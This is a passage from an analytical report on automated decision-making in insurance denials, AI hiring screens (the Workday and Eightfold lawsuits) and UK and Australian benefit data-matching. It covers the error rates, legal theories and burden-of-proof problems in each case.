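At KFF's rates, the insurer could have been wrong in anywhere from 93 to 978 of the 1,000 cases. The reversal rate cannot narrow this range because people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, or a doctor willing to write a letter. Some people with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal. The lender in the credit example had a similar problem with the applicants it refused.

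A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked necessary documents. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, but 43% in Affordable Care Act plans. One possible reason is that an independent body automatically reviews any denial a Medicare Advantage plan upholds, which may encourage plans to review the first appeal more carefully.

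Checking a random sample of the unappealed denials would be more informative. If independent doctors reviewed 200 of the 885 and disagreed with 40, the error rate among all 885 would probably be between about 14% and 26%.

An insurer has little financial reason to pay for such a check. Suppose each denial saves $4,000, roughly the price of ten days in the facilities the plaintiffs used. The 1,000 denials save $4 million, and the insurer then pays $372,000 for the 93 that are reversed. It keeps about $3.63 million, or 91%, before administrative costs. If 177 of the remaining denials are wrong, $708,000 of that sum is money it should have spent on care, even if it made every mistake in good faith. A penalty of about $7,600 for each reversal, on top of the cost of the care, would cancel out that $708,000.

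### The case for automated review

In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers took a median of about one day to decide a standard request, although the rules allowed 14. KFF thinks AI and electronic systems probably account for part of this speed. UnitedHealth Group argues that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control spending by managing care in this way. It also quotes the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, on the value of such tools for reducing inappropriate care.

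A forecast can be useful to patients too. A coordinator who ignores an accurate forecast may not arrange home care in time, leaving a patient who is well enough to go home in a nursing home for another week. Software also gives the same estimate for the same data, while two coordinators might disagree.

Two patients with similar records may still have different needs. According to the plaintiffs, Frank Perry, who had fallen repeatedly, lost his cover in December 2023 before his therapy had progressed to climbing stairs. He could not get up the stairs to his apartment and had to stay in a hotel. A therapist who had asked about his home would have known about the stairs. A quick decision clearly helps patients whose insurer approves their care, but its only effect on those wrongly refused is that they have to appeal sooner.

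### WISeR: automated review in traditional Medicare

On 1 January 2026 Medicare began its own test of such technology, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Traditional Medicare requires prior authorisation for few services. WISeR adds others, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and incontinence devices, in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. According to KFF, CMS is using WISeR to test technologies such as AI on services it considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse.

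There is a precedent for expecting savings in an earlier model that required prior authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance journeys. It saved Medicare about $650 million over four years, and CMS then extended it to the whole country. WISeR covers treatments that have not yet begun, so a wrong refusal delays care instead of interrupting it, though delay is still serious for someone with a wound that will not heal.

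Appeals may reveal even less about mistakes in traditional Medicare than in Medicare Advantage. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of traditional Medicare's prior authorisation denials and won 28.7% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 denials, that is 64 appeals and 18 reversals, while 936 denials were not appealed. A firm reviewing these requests would gain from every denial that stood, right or wrong, if it received a share of the savings, but not if it received a flat fee for each review.

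### Appealing from a nursing-home bed

Glennette Kell could not walk when UnitedHealthcare told her on 14 September 2023 that it would stop paying for her care two days later. Surgeons had immobilised her left leg with a metal frame and four pins. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, she appealed to KePRO, an independent review organisation, which ruled on 27 September that ending her care was not appropriate. The ruling came 11 days after payments were due to stop and one day after a second denial arrived. When she received another notice on 5 October, KePRO sided with the insurer, and she spent about $10,000 of her own money on care.

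The plaintiffs allege that the company issues a new denial after every successful appeal, which the company disputes. KePRO's change of mind does not prove either side right, because a patient may need nursing care in September and no longer need it in October. But with each new date, the insurer can refuse again and the patient faces another short deadline.

Patients must also decide whether to appeal before they know the full reasons for the decision. According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, they first get a notice that their cover is ending, and get a detailed explanation only if they appeal. They then have to gather medical evidence while they are ill, as do people disputing a benefits decision. Perry's wife, a doctor, phoned the company to dispute one of its refusals, and it eventually agreed to pay, but few patients have a doctor in the family.

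Patients normally have to complete four stages of appeal before they can sue: a review by an independent organisation, a second review by the same organisation, a hearing before an administrative law judge and another before the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the eight plaintiffs had completed all four. Judge Tunheim let the case go ahead anyway, partly because care stops during an appeal unless the patient can pay for it. He distinguished this from an earlier case in which benefits continued during the appeal, so waiting did no irreparable harm. A later payment could refund Kell's $10,000 but could not help Carol Clemens, who, according to the plaintiffs, suffered a severe brain bleed six days after she had to go home.

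In November 2023 Kell had another operation, and her doctor again referred her to a nursing facility. She went home because she expected UnitedHealthcare to refuse coverage. An insurer's denial and reversal rates don't include patients who never request coverage because they expect a refusal.

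## Hiring: applicants screened by software they never chose

At about 1:30 one weekend morning, Derek Mobley got an email rejecting him for a job. He wondered who would be reading applications at that hour and concluded, as he later told the Wall Street Journal, "this is not a human". Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that he had been looking for work since losing an IT job around 2017. He is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday, a Californian firm, and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

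No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against Mobley or anyone else. Like Gene Lokken, Mobley knew the result but could not tell whether software had influenced it. The time of a rejection email is weak evidence that AI was used, because an employer can schedule rejections for the night or automatically turn down everyone without a required licence, and neither needs AI.

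A hundred rejections also prove little on their own. If each employer independently offered a job to 2% of applicants as well qualified as Mobley, about 13% of such people who applied to 100 employers would be rejected by all of them (0.98¹⁰⁰). To show discrimination, the plaintiffs need to know what happened to many applicants, and Mobley could see only his own results.

### Three features and two answers

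The lawsuit concerns three features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest. Workday is the provider and each employer is a deployer. The recruiter who sees the label is a professional user, and the applicant is an affected person who usually has to use Workday's platform to apply.

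Workday says the claims are false. In *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, its spokesperson told ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". The spokesperson also said the company tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

Even if the statement about qualifications is true, it may not defeat the lawsuit. Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, has had asthma and cancer. She alleges that screening tools can detect signs of medical leave or treatment in an applicant's record and mark her down for them. An eight-month gap looks like ordinary career information but may be due to chemotherapy. A neutral criterion can still be unlawful under disparate impact, the form of liability that the CFPB removed from its credit rules. Hughes still has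 to show that the tools used such signs and that this affected her applications.

The statement about control raises the question of whether Workday belongs in the case at all, since employers are the ones who hire.

### When a vendor is the employer's agent

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. The federal laws on age and disability discrimination have similar wording. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it did not support his claim that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She allowed him to file a revised complaint.

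In July 2024 Judge Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims in Mobley's revised complaint but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. The law firm Epstein Becker Green says she relied on an earlier appeal ruling, under which an agent may be liable when an employer delegates functions that employers traditionally perform. Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers delegated the rejection of applicants to its tools. Lin took his allegations as true, as judges do when deciding whether a claim can proceed, and held that on his account the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process".

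She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer chose the rule. Seyfarth, another law firm, thought the ruling could expand liability for vendors and employers that use their tools.

Opacity complicates this theory because an agent in law normally acts under the control of the person it works for, and an employer that cannot inspect Workday's rules seems to have little control over how the tools apply them. *Algorithm as Agent*, a Stanford Law Review essay by Chang, argues that the employer still has enough control because it can override a result, audit the output, switch a feature off or cancel the contract. Similarly, a lawyer can be a hospital's agent even if the hospital does not understand everything the lawyer does.

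If Chang is right, Workday's statement that customers keep full control helps both sides. It helps the plaintiffs because control by the employer is part of what makes someone an agent, and it helps Workday because an employer that makes its own decisions has not delegated them. Chang would look at what recruiters do. If they are free to reject a recommendation but almost never do, the vendor has in effect made the decision and is an agent, but the vendor is not an agent if they treat the recommendation as one consideration among several. The CJEU used a similar test in SCHUFA, when it asked whether lenders drew strongly on the score.

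### How far people follow a biased recommendation

An experiment at the University of Washington suggests that a human decision at the end may do little to correct a biased tool. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations. In each round, participants saw five candidates and picked three to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. Names and membership of affinity groups signalled race. The recommendations came from simulated AI models, so the researchers could set how strongly each one favoured a group.

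Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or when the recommendations favoured neither group. When the AI favoured one group, they also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even when they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

This is a very clear case of over-trust. The four main candidates were equally good, so the AI's preference for one race gave participants no useful information, and their choices without AI show that they could manage without it. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype, a modest gain against an effect that could reach 90%.

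The participants were members of the public who had nothing at stake and were choosing among fictional men. A recruiter who knows the job might be more likely to resist a biased recommendation, or less likely with 300 applications to review before a deadline. The experiment did not test whether Workday's tools are biased, but it weakens the argument that a biased ranking is harmless as long as a person makes the final choice. That argument doesn't fully hold up in law either. Chang cites Supreme Court rulings under which a biased step can be unlawful even if the hiring process as a whole produces balanced results, and a manager's judgment does not necessarily excuse a biased recommendation that led to the decision.

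### The same mistake at every employer

A recruiter who wrongly rejects an applicant affects their chances at one job, but a screening tool used by many employers can wrongly reject the same applicant at one after another. The harm is then larger than the tool's error rate suggests.

Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to the same three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers screen separately, they wrongly reject different people. If all three use one tool that gives a person the same result each time, they all reject the same 200 people. The last column of the table covers the case where two employers share a tool and the third screens separately.

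| Number of employers that wrongly reject a person | Three separate screens | One shared screen | Two share, one separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 800 | 640 |
| One | 384 | 0 | 160 |
| Two | 96 | 0 | 160 |
| All three | 8 | 200 | 40 |
| Total wrongful rejections | 600 | 600 | 600 |

There are 600 wrongful rejections in every column, and each employer makes 200 of them, so an employer that measured its own error rate would find no difference. But an applicant rejected by one employer can take a job at another. Eight people end up with no offer when the employers use separate screens, compared with 200 when they all share one. If a single employer screens differently from the rest, the number falls to 40. This benefits applicants, but the employer has no particular reason to consider that when it chooses its software.

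With ten employers, separate screens would shut out about one suitable applicant in ten million from all ten (0.2¹⁰), while a shared screen would still shut out one in five.

Real hiring falls somewhere between these cases. Recruiters who have never met may all dislike the same gap in a résumé, so their mistakes are not independent either. Employers that use the same vendor may also see different scores for the same person, because Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a particular posting. Someone could be "low" for one job and "strong" for another. A fault in how the tool reads résumés would affect an applicant more consistently across jobs. If it failed to recognise a foreign qualification, for example, the applicant would lose credit for it with every employer that used the tool and asked for an equivalent.

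Neither the employer nor the applicant can easily discover this. Like the lender in the credit example, the employer does not learn how the people it rejected would have done. The applicant sees rejections from several companies but doesn't know which of them used the tool. A vendor that can compare results across its customers has the best chance of noticing that the same people keep ranking lowest. Workday's data would be extensive. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that the company processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, though not all of its customers use the AI features.

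### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified Mobley's age claim as a collective action, which the Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows. People who may have suffered the same treatment receive a notice and can choose to join. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Workday asked her to demand more evidence because the two sides had already begun exchanging it, but she applied the usual test of whether the complaint contains substantial allegations that the people are in a similar position. She found it plausible that Workday had subjected them all to one policy, the use of its AI recommendations.

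Chang writes that Workday disclosed about 1.1 billion applications for the period in question, and calls this potentially the largest collective ever certified. The number of people who joined is far smaller, at more than 15,000 according to an order of 7 October 2026 reported in Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

Joining the collective was hard because applicants do not know whether the tools ever scored them. One proposal in the case had applicants list the employers they had applied to, so that an outside administrator could check the names against Workday's list of customers that had switched on the AI features. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to cover Spotlight and Fetch, which Workday had acquired by buying HiredScore in 2024. Workday could exclude a customer by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings,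 or had never used them to screen anyone.

The orders of 2026 decided which claims could continue:

- On 6 March, Lin held that the age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, which Workday disputed. HR Dive reports that she dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to correct them. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order had changed little.
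- On 22 June, she allowed the corrected California claims and Hughes's disability claim. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.
- In early July, she refused to let Workday appeal at once against the ruling on age claims by applicants. Mealey's, in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), reports her view that an appeal at this stage would not bring the case materially closer to its end.

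The June order matters most for applicants outside California. Workday's lawyers had argued that California law should not apply when a Texan applies to a Texas employer for a job in Texas. Lin disagreed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, which Workday did not dispute, according to HR Dive. Lin also held that under California law Workday would be liable for its own part in any discrimination, whether or not its customers were liable too. If the plaintiffs prove their claims, Workday could therefore be liable under California law for rejections across the country.

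The federal government has turned against disparate impact claims in employment, as it has in credit. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work, took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website in January 2025, and the president ordered agencies that April to give disparate impact cases low priority. But private plaintiffs can still sue, and because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, an agency cannot remove it by changing a regulation, as the CFPB did for loans. Chang argues that the agent theory is equally secure because it depends on the wording of the statute and ordinary agency law, not on the EEOC's support.

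### Can thousands of applicants sue together?

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. People are generally included in a class action without having to sign up, unlike in the age collective. The plaintiffs argue that the case is too costly and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they also say Workday's tools apply common screening logic across employers, so a court could decide for everyone at once whether the tools disadvantaged protected groups.

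Workday replied on 10 November, opposing the classes and asking Lin to break up the age collective. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective.

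The dispute over whether applicants can sue together is partly about correlated rejection. If the tools work in much the same way for every employer, applicants are likely to face the same bias wherever they apply, and one trial could settle whether the scores are biased. If each employer's settings change the results substantially, the harm is less concentrated, but thousands of people would have to prove their cases separately. Workday's description of its product fits the second case. If it is accurate, correlated rejection is somewhat less of a concern, but applicants would find it harder to share the cost of a lawsuit.

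The plaintiffs' declarations mention 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says applicants describe the same outcomes from both, either rejection or silence. This weakens the plaintiffs' evidence, since more than four in five of those employers were not using the features. But most applications fail wherever people send them, so testing whether the tools make a difference would require comparing how often each kind of employer rejects similar applicants, and for which groups the rate is higher. The plaintiffs can also use Workday's point, because it shows that applicants cannot recognise AI screening from their side.

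The plaintiffs have trouble getting the evidence for such a comparison. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs had also asked for the data from Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge refused this request in May 2026, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously without the plaintiffs being able to check those tests. One argument for the privilege is that companies might stop looking for unfavourable results if they had to hand them over. Still, applicants have no reason to treat tests they cannot see as evidence.

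Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, Workday wants her to dismiss without prejudice the claims of those who joined, which would leave each free to start a separate case.

### The lawsuit against Eightfold

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on 20 January 2026, concerns software that Eightfold sells to recommend candidates to recruiters. Chang reports that the plaintiffs, whose lawyers include a former chair of the EEOC, are suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. These laws regulate companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. Discrimination law, by contrast, requires applicants to show how a tool treats whole groups.

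If the court accepts that Eightfold's assessments are consumer reports, applicants would gain rights that Mobley did not have. An employer would have to tell an applicant in writing that it wanted a report, and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer would have to send her a copy and a summary of her rights. She could then dispute anything inaccurate, and Eightfold would normally have 30 days to investigate. Under the federal act, a court can award each person between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful breach, so a company that wilfully breached the rights of a million applicants could owe between $100 million and $1 billion.

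The most valuable of these rights is probably the right to receive a copy before being rejected. An applicant would no longer have to guess from the time of an email whether software was involved. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, says experts think lawsuits over hiring tools may be rare because many applicants do not know that employers use them. The rights would also cover everyone, including a young white man if the software had recorded the wrong dates for his last job.

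They would be less useful against a bad prediction. An applicant can prove that she worked somewhere until 2024 and not 2022, but not that she would have been good at a job she never had. A report with correct facts and a poor score might give her nothing to dispute. Her copy, like an American loan refusal letter, also wouldn't show any pattern across applicants. The approach helps her contest facts, and it may help with recourse if the report shows her what the software missed.

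### What applicants lose when recruiters distrust AI

Applicants can also lose out because an employer refuses to use AI that works. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines to randomly assign about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters decided whom to hire, based on the interview and a standardised test.

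AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18%, and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had forecast that they would do worse. Because the last two increases are almost the same, the additional recruits seem to have stayed about as often as the others. Transcripts of the AI interviews contained more information relevant to hiring. The system asked the questions, as Google's AMIE did with patients.

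About 8.7% of applicants interviewed by people received an offer, compared with 9.7% of those interviewed by the AI. A company that followed its recruiters' forecast and kept human interviews for 70,000 applicants would have made roughly 700 fewer offers, assuming it had jobs to fill. Neither the applicants who missed out nor the recruiters would have known this, and nothing in the recruiters' daily work would have contradicted their low opinion of AI interviews.

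Applicants in the experiment were less sceptical of AI than surveys might suggest. Of those who had a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer, whereas two-thirds of Americans in a Pew survey cited by ITPro did not want to apply for a job with an employer that used AI in hiring. The two groups live in different countries, and interviews differ from rankings because applicants can at least hear the questions and answer them. The experiment is good evidence for letting AI conduct interviews of this kind, but it did not test software that sorts applicants before a person has read anything.

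### What each party risks

An applicant usually can't see how the software ranked her, and often doesn't know that it did. If it ranks her too low, she misses out on the job and may miss out on others the same way. Even if she distrusts the tool, she has no practical way to avoid it, because refusing to apply through the platform means giving up the job.

The recruiter sees the ranking but not how the software produced it. Suppose she has 400 applications and reads the top 40, at two minutes each. She finishes in 80 minutes but never sees a good candidate ranked 200th. If she distrusts the ranking and reads everything, she needs more than 13 hours. As a compromise, she could read the top 40 and another 20 chosen at random from the rest, which takes 40 more minutes and gives her some idea of what the tool is missing.

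Employers are liable for discrimination in their own hiring, even if it comes from a tool whose workings they cannot inspect. Unlike applicants, they can see the outcome for everyone who applied, so they can compare selection rates by race, sex or age where they hold that data. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent cases which show that an employer can defeat a claim without the court deciding whether it used AI, so an applicant can lose without learning what screened her.

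A vendor in Workday's position faces claims from applicants it never sold to or dealt with directly. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, so a fault that makes each employer miss one or two good candidates could bring the vendor thousands of claims. Its contracts may pass some of this risk to customers, by limiting what it owes them or making them cover its losses, but those terms do not bind the applicants.

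The agent theory would not cover every provider. Chang argues that a company that publishes a model for anyone to download is not the agent of an employer that installs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the company. Only the employer would then be liable. Hundreds of employers could run the same free model and reject the same people, who would have to sue each employer separately.

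## Benefits: payments stopped after a data match

In autumn 2025 a British family could lose its child benefit because of an airline booking, even if nobody boarded the plane. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family lost it after their child had a seizure at the departure gate. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad, although most of them were entitled to the money.

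The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) shows that the analysis behind the stopped payments was a data match, not a learned model. HMRC sent claimants' names, National Insurance numbers, dates of birth and addresses to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. However, the OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, describes the analysis as likely to involve AI.

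A simple rule can be as opaque as a complex model to the staff who act on it and the people it affects. Anyone can understand this one, but neither the claimants nor the HMRC staff who dealt with them could check the records behind it. The records came mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they included people who cancelled or missed their flight. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the data on arrivals were not on the systems the Home Office uses for sharing.

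### The check that HMRC dropped

HMRC had tested the match in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office had warned that travel data alone could not establish residency, so experienced staff first checked payroll tax (PAYE) records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain. They opened enquiries only into claimants with no such signs, and found 61% of them ineligible. HMRC's other child benefit checks found fraud or error in about 50% of cases.

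At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff they had expected were not available, and they thought the check was too complicated for the temporary replacements. The match also began to cover absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. Nobody at HMRC had planned this change, and nobody noticed it at first because the share of claimants matched stayed about the same.

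HMRC's evidence that the match worked came from a process that included the check, so HMRC was then relying on the match more than that evidence justified. Hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis alert made a similar mistake when they relied on results from other hospitals. The cross-government board that had approved the wider use of the data did not know about the changes, and its rules did not require HMRC to report them.

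HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check in late October and automatically restored 5,327 payments, more than a fifth of those it had stopped. It already had the evidence supporting these families when it stopped their payments.

### Why a good signal gives so many false alarms

Few claimants move abroad without telling HMRC. In the pilot, HMRC eventually judged 2,245 of the 200,000 claimants ineligible, or 1.1%. If everyone else was entitled, the match wrongly flagged 1,938 of the other 197,755, or about 1%. But entitled claimants outnumbered ineligible ones 88 to 1, so that 1% was almost as many people as the ineligible claimants the match caught. Of the 4,183 people flagged, 46% were false alarms.

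The table shows what the payroll check did to that share, and what would happen if the same match looked for something rarer.

| Per 200,000 claimants | Flagged and ineligible | Flagged but entitled | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, travel match alone | 2,245 | 1,938 | 46% |
| Pilot, after the payroll check | 2,245 | 1,411 | 39% |
| Travel match alone, if a quarter as many people were ineligible | 561 | 1,955 | 78% |

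The last row is an illustration in which the match is exactly as accurate as in the first row, but almost four in five flags are false because fewer people are ineligible. An official who hears that a match is wrong about only 1% of entitled people may wrongly conclude that a flagged person is almost certainly ineligible.

The pilot gives no count of misses (people who had left but did not appear in the match). The first row also counts as entitled everyone the payroll check removed.

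People who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and across the land border were more likely to be wrongly flagged, because they looked as though they had never returned. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were entitled to their payments, according to a letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026).

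### How many families were entitled

The first counts of mistaken suspensions were misleading. HMRC admitted to 3,673 in a letter covering the period to the end of October 2025, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*. By the end of December, payments had resumed for 17,048 claimants, as Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* explains. HMRC had confirmed only about 12,800 claimants as eligible by then. Reports relayed by Polish Express by January nevertheless gave 17,048 as the number of mistaken suspensions, or 72% of the total, with just over 1,100 people ineligible and more than 5,500 cases open.

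On 27 July 2026, the count was about 14,400 eligible and 9,300 ineligible (39%), with around 100 cases still open. So at least 2,500 of the people whose payments had resumed by December must have turned out to be ineligible.

Of the cases closed by the end of December, 8% were ineligible, compared with 41% of those closed by the end of February. The share rose because entitled families tend to answer quickly, while people who have left the country have little reason to answer.

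The 39% is also uncertain, because Marks's figures do not separate people who had demonstrably moved away from people whose payments HMRC ended because they did not reply. The 9,300 could include entitled parents who never opened the letter or gave up on the form. HMRC had counted about 9,600 people as ineligible in February, and the number fell as some of them asked it to reconsider.

HMRC thinks the rate was lower than in the pilot because it had started letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made confirming eligibility easier. Some ineligible people may have passed the phone check, but some entitled people may also have lost their benefit in the pilot because it required documents. The figures don't show which happened more often.

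### When the payment stops first

HMRC suspended each payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, and then asked the claimant to prove that she lived in Britain. This reversed the burden of proof, because HMRC had not yet shown that she was ineligible. She had a month to send bank statements, a letter from the child's school, a summary from her doctor and return tickets, which families that had never flown did not have. For recorded trips to most other European countries, HMRC also sent claimants an untested 14-page form with 73 questions.

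Suspending payments first also changes who loses money while the case is open. At 2026–27 rates, child benefit is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one, or about £172 a month for a family of average size. One month's suspension would withhold about £1.6 million from the 9,300 ineligible families and £2.5 million from the 14,400 entitled ones. The entitled families had to manage without the money until HMRC backdated their payments.

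The best argument for suspending first is that money paid to someone abroad may be hard to recover. But £1.6 million is less than 3% of the £60 million HMRC says the exercise saved, so HMRC could have given every claimant a month's notice at little cost. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal HMRC document that gives another reason, which is that suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". It did, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls, with families in effect doing the checks that HMRC had dropped.

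HMRC says it used no automated decision-making, because staff suspended payments manually. But a temporary worker with no payroll check to consult had little basis for overruling the match.

HMRC monitored how many ineligible claims it found and how much it saved, but had no direct measure of what happened to entitled claimants. It recognised the problem in mid-October, from phone calls and letters from members of Parliament, while The Detail and the Guardian were investigating. It nevertheless opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. Complaints about child benefit checks hardly changed, and by April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of only £3,200 in compensation. HMRC pointed to these low figures, but they are weak evidence that little harm was done, because parents who have just got their money back may not want to fill in another form.

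The Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach cavalier. Marks apologised, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, and HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first, uses ferry and rail data as well as flight data, and leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. By late July, HMRC had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new cases and found nearly half of those claimants ineligible. That share may change considerably, as the early rate did in the first rollout.

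### Robodebt

Australia had already reversed the burden of proof on a much larger scale. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, so the agency divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

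Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in a six-month job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six months, when she earned nothing. Averaging gives her 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she claimed benefits. The agency would conclude that she had hidden 13,000 dollars and demand money back. The debt would be false even though both sets of records are accurate. The method makes this error for people with irregular work, who are also especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

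To dispute the debt, people had to find payslips or bank statements that could be several years old. Many paid because they couldn't find these records or assumed the government's figures must be right. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after raising unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was unfair and illegal. It found that officials had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law. The government had already refunded the debts and agreed in 2020 to pay 112 million dollars to settle a class action. In September 2025, after the inquiry revealed how much officials had known, the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars.

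HMRC's match was better than income averaging, because a long absence in travel records is a real reason to ask a question. But in both cases, officials treated an indication as enough to act on and left the affected person to disprove it.

### A model that chooses whom to review

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most other British benefits, is now testing a learned model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, for a check called a Targeted Case Review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says the model only helps officials prioritise cases and staff will always decide the outcome. A review can find that a claimant gets too much or too little, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains.

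This is a change of policy. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select reviews (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024)). In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and how the results differed between groups. The department gave no figures and replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). That reply is consistent with the trial if a review does not count as a fraud investigation.

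The DWP says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. That saving supports reviewing claims, but it is little evidence of whether the model chooses them well. Researchers at the University of York's Administrative Fairness Lab object that only 21% of reviews find a payment error.

The low rate at which reviews find errors is also the best argument for trying a model. At 21%, staff need about 4,760 reviews to find 1,000 errors, so 3,760 people are reviewed unnecessarily. If a model doubled the rate, staff would need only 2,380 reviews, 1,380 of them unnecessary. But claimants would benefit only if the department then did fewer reviews. It is extending the programme, so it could find more errors without reducing the number of people reviewed unnecessarily.

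A review can be a serious matter for the claimant. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. They expect the scheme to reach millions in the coming years.

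### Unequal flagging and the case for secrecy

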